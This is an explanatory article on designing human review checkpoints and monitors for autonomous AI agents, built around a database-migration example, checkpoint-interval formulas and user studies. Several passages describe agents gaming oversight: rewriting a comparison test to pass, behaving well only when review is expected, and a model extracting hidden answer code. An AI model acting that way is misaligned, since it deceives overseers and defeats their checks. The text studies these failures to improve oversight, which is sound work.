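# Designing review checkpoints and information for the oversight of autonomous agents

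## What a review checkpoint is and what its designer decides

A review checkpoint is a point in an AI agent's work where a person examines what the agent has done or is about to do, and decides what happens next. The person may approve the work, change it, undo it or stop it. Checkpoints became a design problem when AI systems moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. A chatbot's user reads the answer it produces, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks, and some of those actions cannot be undone.

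Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as commands, edits, messages or payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. A trajectory is the ordered record of these observations and actions on one task. The reviewer is the person who decides at a checkpoint, with or without the help of software.

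### A database migration in forty steps

Suppose an online retailer asks a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent needs about 40 steps, which is an ordinary length. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, a 2026 measurement study, found that most combinations of model and task averaged between 12 and 62 turns, with some runs far longer.

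| Steps | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Reads the layout of the old database, counts the records, writes a plan | Nothing to undo |
| 9–11 | Makes a backup and creates an empty new database | Yes |
| 12–25 | Writes conversion scripts and tries them on a sample | Yes |
| 26–33 | Converts and copies all the records | Yes, by running the copy again |
| 34 | Switches the company's website to the new database | Yes at first, less easily with every new order |
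| 35 | Emails every customer marked as willing to receive mail | No |
| 36–38 | Compares the new records with the old | Nothing to undo |
| 39 | Deletes the old database and the backup | No |
| 40 | Reports that the job is done | Nothing to undo |

Suppose at step 14 the agent writes a script that treats a blank in the marketing consent column as a yes. Every record arrives and the totals match, but at step 35, customers who never agreed to marketing emails receive one.

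The company could guard against this with a gate, a checkpoint where the agent must wait for approval before it acts. Or it could use an audit, a review of actions the agent has already taken, such as reading the conversion scripts after step 25. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Every checkpoint is a gate under that definition, but a wider sense that includes audits is more useful here because much review happens while the agent keeps working.

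### The four design choices

The designer first decides when review happens. A reviewer can step in at fixed intervals, before certain kinds of action, when a warning sign appears, or when the agent asks. A gate before step 35 would stop the email, but the agent would have written the faulty script 21 steps earlier and would have to repeat the whole copy. An audit after step 25 would catch the fault before the copy began, but the reviewer would have to read code that is usually fine.

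The designer also decides what the reviewer sees, because even a well-timed gate does little good if it presents the wrong material. At the gate before step 35, the company might show the text of the email and the number of recipients, and both would look right. The reviewer could spot the fault only if the company also showed how the agent built the list, for example by including the script from step 14 or a few old records beside their converted versions.

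A designer also decides what each side knows about what the other observes. If the agent's commands go into a log that the reviewer reads, and the company has told the agent so, each command is a public action: both parties observe it, and each knows that the other does. A private action is one that only the party taking it observes. Anything the agent does outside the log is private, and so is a reviewer's comparison of 200 records at night if it leaves no trace that the agent could find. The information structure is the full specification of who observes which actions, signals and facts, when they observe them, and who knows that they are under observation. It matters mainly for an agent whose conduct changes with the review it expects. If an agent merely makes slips, the bug at step 14 does not depend on who is looking.

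Last, the designer decides what the reviewer can do. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a proposed action. A reviewer can also undo an action, but only if someone has prepared for that. If the company postpones step 39 until a month after the switch, a mistake in the copy can be repaired during that month, and no reviewer has had to read anything. Designers can also bar the agent from dangerous actions altogether. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that worked overnight under a policy that allowed inspection, reporting, tool-building and reversible local maintenance, and ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes to the system. An agent under that policy needs few gates, but it could not finish the migration, because the policy forbids deleting the old database.

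### Three reasons for review

The bug at step 14 is an honest error, in which the agent had the right goal but carried it out badly. Such errors occur at some rate whether or not anyone is watching, so they call for a scheduling model. The designer can treat them much as an engineer treats faults in a machine, by estimating how often they occur, how much damage they do before anyone notices, and how much effort an inspection takes.

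An agent can also do the wrong thing while making no mistakes in execution. Suppose the company asked it to leave out records that are "no longer needed", and the agent drops every account without an order in the past five years, including invoices that the company must keep for the tax office. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which implicit limits apply, whether the agent should come back for consent, and how often. Being better at writing scripts would not help in either case, because the person who gave the instruction has the missing information. Review then serves to pass that information to the agent, and a model of the review has to represent what each side knows and the burden of asking a question.

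The third possibility is that the agent pursues something other than what the company wants. Perhaps its training rewarded passing tests, and at steps 36–38 it rewrites the comparison to make it pass. The review policy is then one of the causes of the agent's behaviour, which makes this a problem for game theory. If the agent can predict which steps a reviewer will examine, it can behave well at those steps and differently elsewhere, so a schedule that works well against random faults may find nothing.

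A reviewer can rarely tell the three apart from one action. Missing accounts in the new database could result from a bug, a misread instruction, or an agent that left records out to make the move easier. The distinction is useful at the design stage, when the designer is working out which assumptions to rely on. A careful designer will also ask how well the chosen checkpoints would work if the assumption about the agent were wrong.

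### Why neither full approval nor a final check is enough

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's agents complete an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. The two can differ widely. Anthropic timed its coding agent Claude Code in ordinary use and found a median turn of about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. Running time is also an unreliable measure of work done. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set period. In 14 of the 158 runs of the model Astra that they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

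Approving every action on tasks of this length uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. If each approval in the migration takes two minutes, the reviewer spends 80 minutes on it, and an agent that could have worked through the night stops at step 1 until morning. Reviewers may also have several agents to oversee. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.6% of the people using the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI, which makes it, had five or more agents running at once at some point in a single week of June 2026. Five migrations would put 200 approvals in front of one person, and people who face a stream of such prompts begin to approve without reading. Even a reviewer who reads every prompt can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, because the script at step 14 and the email at step 35 each look plausible when judged alone.

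Checking only the result takes less work, but it comes too late to fix some mistakes. In the migration, the final check happens after the email has gone out and the agent has deleted the only records the new ones could be compared with. The problem is worse in longer tasks. If each of the 40 steps had an independent 1% chance of containing an error, about a third of all migrations would contain at least one, and everything built on an early error might need to be redone.

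A final check can also pass work that should fail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that work by OpenAI's research agents can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial correction. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught a model improving its results in ways the task disallowed, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

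### What current guidance asks for

Guidance now favors a middle course between these two policies. In May 2026 an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a statement of research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report's tenth principle, on human oversight, is based on the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It calls for structured human decisions at defined intervention points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. This can take four forms: approval before an action, live monitoring, review in batches, and review with the help of other AI systems.

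The same Singapore principle allows an agent more autonomy as it demonstrates reliability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats an agent as less autonomous the more often it pauses for approval, so more autonomy here means fewer pauses. Developers should build in the means of pausing and use performance data when they relax a requirement, while the deploying organisation chooses the mix of oversight that suits its setting. For the migration, this would plausibly mean gates before steps 35 and 39, lighter oversight for the scripts, and fewer interruptions once several migrations have gone well.

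This advice is sound, but it leaves open how many "defined intervention points" the company should have, how far apart to put them, and what to show the reviewer at each. A larger gap concerns agents that pursue misaligned goals while functioning as engineered. The companion report sets these aside and states that its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Earned autonomy is weakest against the agents it sets aside. A record of 20 clean migrations is good evidence about an agent that makes unintentional errors at a steady rate, but much poorer evidence about one that behaves well because it expects review, since the reward for a clean record is less review.

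### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. A strategy is one party's plan for every situation it might meet. For example, the company's strategy could be "Review every migration before step 39", and the agent's could be "Run the full comparison at steps 36–38 only when a review is likely".

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose a review takes the company an hour, a skipped comparison does it more harm than losing that hour, and the agent's training rewards finishing quickly but more heavily penalises being caught skipping the comparison. If the company always reviewed, the agent would always run the comparison, and the company would do better to stop reviewing. If it never reviewed, the agent would skip the comparison, and the company would do better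 to start. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium the company reviews at random some of the time and the agent skips the comparison some of the time.

That outcome changes if the company can commit to a review policy, which means announcing it and keeping to it even when a given review no longer seems worthwhile. A company can do this if software picks one migration in five for review and no manager can waive the choice. It can then keep the review rate high enough to make skipping unattractive, although nearly every review will then find nothing wrong.

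The hidden action problem, which economists also call moral hazard, is the difficulty of giving someone reason to act well when only noisy signs of the act are visible. The company may never see whether the agent compared the records carefully. It sees customer complaints three weeks later, which can have other causes.

Economists developed these ideas for owners and managers, insurers and the insured. Kolt applies them to AI agents, where he finds the same problems of unequal information, discretionary authority and loyalty. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. An employee who expects a review has a salary and a reputation to lose. A trained model's behaviour depends instead on what its training has disposed it towards, so the company would have to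 test whether announcing a review rate changes that behaviour at all.

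## Spacing checkpoints to catch honest mistakes

For an agent that makes honest errors at a steady rate, the best spacing of checks balances the reviewer's time against the work the agent must repeat after a mistake. Simple algebra gives a first estimate of this spacing.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a review takes c seconds, each step has a probability e of introducing an error, and redoing a step takes r seconds. The reviewer looks at the work every n steps, notices any error, and sends the agent back to the step where it occurred.

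The review adds c/n seconds to each step on average. Errors add the rest. A stretch of n steps contains an error with a probability of about en, provided that en is small. The error could fall anywhere in the stretch, so on average the agent has to redo about half of the n steps, at r seconds each. The expected redo time is therefore en × rn/2 seconds for the stretch, or ern/2 for each step:

Cost per step ≈ c/n + ern/2

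A longer interval shrinks the first term and swells the second. The slope of the total is −c/n² + er/2, which reaches zero at

n = √(2c/(er))

With a 60-second review, a 1% error rate and 30 seconds to redo a step, the best interval is √(120/0.3) = √400 = 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Review time per step | Redo time per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 s | 0.75 s | 12.75 s |
| 10 | 6 s | 1.5 s | 7.5 s |
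| 20 | 3 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| 40 | 1.5 s | 6 s | 7.5 s |
| 80 | 0.75 s | 12 s | 12.75 s |

The total time per step changes slowly near its minimum, where its two components are equal. Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25%. A designer who overestimates the error rate fourfold will check twice as often as necessary and lose 1.5 seconds per step. A designer can also move a check to a sensible stopping place with little loss. In the database migration, a check after step 25, when the conversion scripts are complete, brings the total to 6.15 seconds per step, compared with 6 seconds for a check after step 20. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tolerance for supercomputers. In one of its examples, checkpointing 20 minutes earlier than the best interval of about two hours kept 99% of the achievable efficiency.

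The choice of units matters more. The formula gives a second of the reviewer's time the same weight as a second of the agent's, which is reasonable if the reviewer sits waiting for the agent. If the reviewer does other work meanwhile and the company values the reviewer's time at ten times the agent's, c becomes 600 and the best interval rises to about 63 steps.

### Crashes, worn rails and agents

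Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the rule for long computer jobs that might crash. An operator saved the job's state periodically so that a crash would destroy only the work done since the last save. That literature calls each save a "checkpoint", though nobody examines the work. If a save takes time S and crashes come F apart on average, the best interval between saves is √(2SF). Young applied this to an IBM installation with 15-second saves and a failure about every 15 hours of running time, and got an interval of 21 minutes.

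The agent in the example makes an error about once in 3,000 seconds of work, since each step takes 30 seconds and one in a hundred goes wrong. Young's formula then gives √(2 × 60 × 3,000) = 600 seconds, or 20 steps again. The results agree even though Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once. A crash loses the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's error stays hidden and spoils the work done after it, up to the next review. The average loss is half an interval in both cases. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) derives the same average loss for crashes, whatever the distribution of failure times.

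Maintenance inspection is a closer parallel, because a worn rail, like an agent's mistake, stays hidden until someone looks. Suppose each inspection costs c, hidden faults arise at a rate f per month, and each fault does damage worth d per month until an inspector finds it. Inspecting every T months then costs c/T + fdT/2 per month, which has the same form as the agent's cost. The best T is √(2c/(fd)). In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) cite inspection models for railway tracks, drains and factories as a precedent for their own model of agents. Those models balance the labour of early inspection against the repairs and downtime that follow a failure.

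Young's square-root rule is an approximation that works when the time between failures is much longer than the interval between saves. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a correction and compares it with simulations. When each save takes five minutes and failures come 24 hours apart, Daly's interval is 117 minutes and Young's is 120. When failures come every 15 minutes, Daly's is 9.1 minutes and Young's is about 12, and the simple cost model no longer predicts the running time. Likewise, the square-root rule suits an agent that errs in 1% of its steps, but one that errs in 15% needs a fuller calculation.

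*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version of the formula for an agent that redoes the whole stretch after a failed check because the check shows that something is wrong but not where. The agent then repeats n steps rather than n/2, so the 2 under the square root in the approximate formula disappears. The example's interval falls to about 14 steps by the approximate formula and 13 by the exact one.

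The researchers tested the formula on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked each stretch of steps without error, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 times as much work as a step. The formula correctly predicted that intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would require the least total work among those tested. This is good evidence for the algebra but weaker evidence about human review, where the checker can make mistakes and the time a check takes is uncertain.

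Checking time may also depend on how much there is to read. Zhao and colleagues point out that if it grows in proportion to the number of steps, the agent should stop after every step, because waiting saves no checking time. Real reviews probably have a fixed part, such as opening the log and remembering the task, and a part that grows with each step. To a first approximation, only the fixed part belongs in the square-root rule. If the 60 seconds consisted of 20 seconds to get started and 2 seconds for each of 20 steps, the best interval would be between 11 and 12 steps.

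### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

A reviewer who sees that a result is wrong still has to find the step that caused it. To learn how people do this, Zhou and colleagues watched eight participants supervise three commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. After a practice task with a check at every step, the participants checked only at the end.

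Most participants first checked whether the final screen looked right. If it did not, they went through the history from the beginning to diagnose the problem. They then corrected the agent by explaining the mistake, and waited while it redid the work from that point. All 40 trials included the first check, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 to correction. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action itself.

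Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but current products work this way. The researchers also tried nine agent systems and found that requests for confirmation were extremely rare. Some did pause, but only when they could not continue, for instance because they lacked a password.

The model built on these observations divides a task into N steps, each with its own probability of success. After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. Including the starting point and the finished task, there are 2(N + 1) states. At each point, a scheduler either lets the agent run the next step or has the user verify the work. Once a step goes wrong, the work remains incorrect until a person intervenes. The scheduler cannot observe whether the work is correct, but it can calculate the probability. If the user approved everything up to step i, the probability that the work is still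 correct after step j is the product of the success rates of steps i+1 to j.

Let T[i, j] be the expected time still to be spent when the user has approved step i and the next check comes after step j. Let V(i) be the lowest value of T[i, j] over all possible next checks, with V(N) = 0. Then:

T[i, j] = time to confirm at j
+ P(no error up to j) × V(j)
+ the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m−1)]

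The first line covers the check itself. If the work is correct, the user approves it and the task continues from j. If the first error is at m, the user inspects each step from the last approved one up to m and explains the fix, and the agent repeats everything from m to j. The last approved step is then m−1, and the redone work must also be checked. Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of T because every error needs a correction no matter when the check happens. T also excludes the time the agent takes to run each step for the first time, which is the same under every schedule.

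A computer can solve this by dynamic programming, which means solving the smallest remaining problem first and reusing the answer. It starts from the last step, where a check is required, and works backwards, recording the best next check from each point. Toueg and Babaoğlu used the same technique in the early 1980s, in *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, to decide where to save progress in a chain of computing tasks with different success rates. Their program returned to the last save after a failure, whereas Zhou's user can keep the correct steps before the error but has to spend time finding it.

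### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming takes one unit of time, as does diagnosing or redoing a single step.

If the user has approved step 4, only step 5 remains. The check takes 1 unit. With probability 0.15 the step has failed, which adds 1 unit of diagnosis and 1 of redoing, after which the user is back where they started, with step 4 approved and step 5 unchecked. The unknown quantity therefore appears on both sides:

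T[4,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T[4,5])

Moving the unknown to one side gives 0.85 × T[4,5] = 1.3, so T[4,5] is about 1.53.

The same loop occurs from every starting point when the first step after a check fails. In the general formula, m is then i+1, so V(m−1) is V(i), the value the program is calculating. Because the loop has the same probability wherever the next check is, the program can leave that term out, calculate the rest for each possible check, and divide the smallest total by the success rate of step i+1.

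From step 3, the next check can come after step 4 or step 5. Take step 5 first. With probability 0.15, step 4 fails, which takes 1 unit to diagnose and 2 to redo, and returns the user to step 3. With probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails, which takes 2 units to diagnose and 1 to redo, and leaves the user at step 4:

T[3,5] = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T[3,5]) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53)

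This gives 2.0275/0.85, or about 2.39. A check after step 4 instead has a 0.85 chance of leading on to step 5 and a 0.15 chance of leading back to step 3, from which the user would then take the better route:

T[3,4] = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96

So the next check should come after step 5. Continuing backwards gives the full schedule.

| Last approved step | Best next check | Expected remaining time |
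|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The rows for steps 1, 3 and 4 matter only after an error. The paper lists the checks as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→5, which matches this table if each starting number is the next step to run rather than the last one approved.

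The same recursion gives 9.68 units for a user who checks only at the end and 8.96 for one who checks every step. The best schedule takes 7.51 units and puts its early check where the agent is least reliable.

### What the schedule saved

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. The simulation replayed fixed sequences of screens, with errors copied from failures of real agents, so that the agent worked at the same speed and the error occurred in the same place in both conditions. The researchers estimated confirmation and diagnosis times from a ten-person pilot and updated them during the study.

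| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.44% (47.60 s) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.46% (17.41 s) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.64% (49.03 s) |

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them and seven preferred a single check at the end. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but 17% less time diagnosing and 22% less redoing. Each confirmation was 38% shorter on average because it covered fewer steps, which supports the suspicion that review time depends on how many steps each check covers.

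The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. A late error leaves little to redo, so the earlier checks save no time.

The 13.54% probably overstates the average saving in ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one error-free run, but only so that they wouldn't expect an error every time. At the success rates in the table, roughly a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs intermediate checks only add time. Participants also had nothing to do while the agent worked, and execution took up 78% of the total time. Much of the saving was therefore waiting time, which matters less to someone who can leave the agent alone.

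A single check at the end is also an easy baseline to beat. To compare more strategies, the researchers simulated policies that make each step a checkpoint with some fixed probability, running each policy 5,000 times. Average completion time was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between. The model's schedule did slightly better than the best random policy in all three tasks, with the same number of checks. This suggests that most of the gain comes from choosing roughly the right number of checks. The simulations did not include evenly spaced checks, which would have been a harder test than random ones.

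The advantage of exact placement should be larger when some steps are more likely to fail than others. In another simulation, the four middle steps of a 16-step task had a success rate of 75%, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for the steps after, and the optimal checks clustered around the weak steps. When every step had the same success rate, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step if that rate was 70%, but only one check, at the end, if it was 99%. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checks on a task of a given length, although they need more as tasks get longer.

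### When reviewers miss errors or misjudge the rate

Both the square-root rule and Zhou's model assume that a reviewer recognises an error when a check reaches it. In five of the 40 trials in the first study, participants missed an error. In two, the agent had booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive but better connected, which is arguably not an error. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that something was wrong but overlooked the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

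Suppose a reviewer catches an existing error with probability q at each check. On average, the error remains undetected for half an interval before the first check, plus one interval for each of (1 − q)/q misses. The average delay is therefore n × (1/q − 1/2) steps, and the best interval becomes √(c/(er(1/q − 1/2))). At q = 0.5, the best interval falls from 20 steps to between 11 and 12, and the time lost per step rises from 6 seconds to more than 10.

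More frequent checks help here only if the reviewer gets a fresh chance to notice the error each time. That does not happen in Zhou's model, where the user treats every step before an approved one as correct and never looks at it again. Zhao and colleagues calculate what repeated checks of the same step can achieve. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong, that a check passes 20% of the wrong steps and rejects 10% of the right ones, and that the agent retries any rejected step. About 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong after one check. This falls to about 0.3% after two, but only if the second check misses errors independently of the first. Two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same errors.

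Errors must also persist and spread for the interval between checkpoints to matter. Many agents run tests and repair some of their own faults, so the e in the formula should count only errors that remain when a person checks. Some errors don't affect later steps. If an agent puts the wrong brand of flour in a shopping cart but gets everything else right, the user can replace the flour at the end. The fix takes no longer then than it would have earlier, so an early check saves no time. Similarly, two participants in the first study downloaded a spreadsheet and fixed it by hand.

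Designers need an estimate of the error rate, but benchmark scores may not carry over to a company's own systems. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark figure and updating it by Bayes' rule as results come in. For example, a designer could treat a 90% success rate as if it came from ten earlier steps, nine of them correct. After 20 more correct steps and no errors, the estimate would be 29 out of 30, or about 97%. The estimated error rate would be a third of its starting value, and the best interval between checkpoints would be 1.7 times as long.

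However, errors may not occur at a single rate. Zhao and colleagues found that Astra's error rate varied sharply across the arithmetic chain, even though every step was the same kind of sum. Rates can also drift over time. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that when a computer's failures become less frequent during a run, the intervals between checkpoints should lengthen. An agent that misunderstands its instructions is likely to show it early, so it is sensible to make the first check well before the formula's interval has passed.

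### Actions that cannot be undone

The arithmetic so far assumes that the only harm from a mistake is the time needed to redo the work. If the company applied the 20-step rule to its 40-step migration, the checks would come after steps 20 and 40. The agent would email the customers at step 35 and delete the old database at step 39, both before the second check. The first check might well catch the faulty consent script from step 14. But at a 1% error rate, there is a 13% chance of at least one mistake in steps 21 to 34, and redoing those steps would not recall the emails sent at step 35.

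Before such an action, though, a gate is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the time the review takes. If any error in those 14 steps would spoil the email, a 60-second gate before step 35 has a 0.13 chance of preventing the harm. It is therefore worthwhile if the harm is equivalent to more than 60/0.13 seconds of the reviewer's time, or just under eight minutes. Complaints from customers who never agreed to receive marketing would surely exceed that.

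Entering a very large redo time for step 35 in Zhou's recursion would achieve part of this, because the program would then place a check just before that step. The check would cover the steps the agent has already run but not the email itself, which could have the wrong text or recipients even if all the earlier work was sound. To prevent such errors, the reviewer has to see the proposed action, which the model doesn't allow for. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose, as future work, mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

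Reversible actions can also become irreversible if nobody discovers the error in time, because a backup made after the error contains the error too. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) finds that when detection is very slow, the best interval between saves is at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula still holds to a first approximation, provided the average delay is short compared with the time between errors. If customers take three weeks to complain, the company needs a backup from before the migration, kept for longer than three weeks.

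### Errors that come together

The other assumption likely to be wrong is that failures are independent. Young noted in 1974 that computer failures tend to cluster because people mistakenly think they have fixed the cause. He treated failures as random anyway to keep the mathematics manageable.

Suppose that one migration in ten involves an obscure database format, on which the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong, and that it makes no errors on the other migrations. The average error rate is 1%, so the rule prescribes a check every 20 steps for all of them. That is too few checks for the difficult migrations, which need one about every 6 steps, and too many for the easy ones, which need none until the end. The first error a reviewer finds shows that the migration is a difficult one, so the reviewer should then check more often for the rest of the task instead of keeping to the original step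 count.

A designer who knows only a range for the error rate can still bound the expected time per step. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chance of an error at each step stays within a known range, whatever happened before, the expected time lies between its values at the two ends of the range, even if errors are not independent. For example, if the agent is checked every 13 steps and redoes all 13 after a failed check, error rates between 1% and 5% give an expected time of between about 39 and 67 seconds per step, including the 30 seconds of work.

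No such limit exists when a correction fails to remove the cause of the error. Zhou's model assumes that a redone step has the same chance of success as a new one. If the final step in the five-step example succeeded only half the time after a first failure, the expected time from step 4 would rise from 1.53 to 1.90. If the agent lacked the information to do the step at all, the expected time would be infinite. Toueg and Babaoğlu observed that returning a computer to an earlier state works only against transient failures, and that a persistent failure will block the job however often it restarts. A reviewer who sees the same error twice should therefore supply the missing information or take over the step, since another retry is likely to fail too.

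## Triggering review by risk, by warning signs or at the agent's request

A schedule based on step counts does not depend on what the agent is about to do. In the database migration, the square-root rule treats step 34, which puts the new database into service, the same as step 36, which only reads records. The timing of a review can instead depend on the agent's next action, on warning signs in the trajectory, or on a request from the agent.

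### When a gate is worth its price

The chance that a gate prevents harm has two parts: the probability p that the action would cause harm, and the probability d that a reviewer who examines it beforehand would catch the problem. If the harm would cost H, the gate is worthwhile when

p × H × d > cost of the review + cost of the delay

Suppose p is 0.002, d is 0.7, and the review costs $20, including the delay. If the harm would cost $50,000, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.002 × 50,000 × 0.7 = $70, so the company should pay for it. If the harm would cost $2,000, the review prevents an expected loss of only $2.80, and the company loses an average of $17.20 per review. The review breaks even when the harm would cost 20/(0.002 × 0.7), or about $14,300.

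The value of d depends largely on what the reviewer sees. If the gate shows a summary that hides most faults, d might fall to 0.1, and reviewing the $50,000 action would prevent only $10 of expected loss. Even if d is 0.7, an expected loss of $30 remains after the review.

The probability of harm is usually the hardest number to estimate. A company that has run 20 migrations without a problem can't tell whether p is 0.002 or 0.02, because even at 0.02 there is a 67% chance that 20 in a row go well. The difference matters because at 0.02, reviewing the $2,000 action prevents $28 of expected loss and pays for itself. The size of the harm is easier to judge, so it makes sense to start with rules based on that.

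### Rules based on the type of action

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a typical scheme that sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. The last column applies the tiers to the migration.

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Migration steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent proceeds | 1–33, 36–38, 40 |
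| Notify | Medium risk | The agent proceeds and an operator receives notice | 34 |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | 35, 39 |

Software enforces the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so a gate applies no matter how confident the agent is. An automatic filter also blocks clear violations of company policy, leaving people to review the ambiguous cases.

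These rules would not stop the migration at step 14, where the agent writes the faulty consent script, because writing a script is harmless and reversible in itself. The fault would then have to be caught at the step 35 gate.

Rules also fail when they identify actions by name. A gate on the "delete database" tool does not stop a script from issuing the same deletion, so it is safer to withhold permission to delete until someone approves. Similarly, emailing one customer and emailing 100,000 are the same type of action, but a rule should distinguish them by the number of recipients. AWS offers no measurements of how well its tiers work. In terms of the formula, the tiers sort actions by H and leave out p and d.

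### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor is software that scores an agent's trajectory as it grows and triggers a review when the score crosses a threshold. A warning can justify reviewing an action that otherwise would not be worth reviewing, because it indicates that harm is more likely.

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions with p = 0.002, 200 are harmful. The monitor flags 140 of these and 4,990 harmless ones, so a flagged action has about a 2.7% chance of causing harm. Reviewing a flagged $2,000 action now prevents an expected loss of about $38, more than the $20 cost of the review. The other 60 harmful actions go ahead without review.

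That calculation assumes one decision per action. A monitor that scores the whole trajectory after every step can raise a false alarm each time. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same problem arises in software that follows objects through video. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary significance tests no longer guarantee their stated false-alarm rate if someone checks them repeatedly and stops at the first significant result.

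A designer could cut the rate to 0.05% per step, which would keep the total below 5% over 100 steps. But the designer would need to know the maximum number of steps in advance. The lower rate is also stricter than necessary when successive scores are similar, as they tend to be when each covers mostly the same history.

A better approach is to control the false-alarm rate of the whole run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability that a run that would have succeeded ever triggers an alarm. Its procedure records the highest warning score in each past successful run and sets the threshold above nearly all of these peaks. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, it needs at least 59 past successful runs (ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), rounded up). With fewer, it sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

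The warning score can be a running measure of the evidence that a run will fail. After each step, the software divides the probability of the checker's scores so far in a run that fails by their probability in a run that succeeds. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 throughout a successful run. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α, however long the run lasts. An alarm set at 20 would therefore interrupt at most 5% of successful runs.

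In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs and use the peaks of other successful runs to set the threshold. In tests on six datasets and three agents, their method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than simpler uses of the same scores. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

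A simpler monitor may do nearly as well. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which is also calibrated over whole sequences. With 99 known safe sequences and a 5% limit on false alarms, the less strict of the paper's two calibration procedures picks the most sensitive threshold that would have flagged at most four of those sequences.

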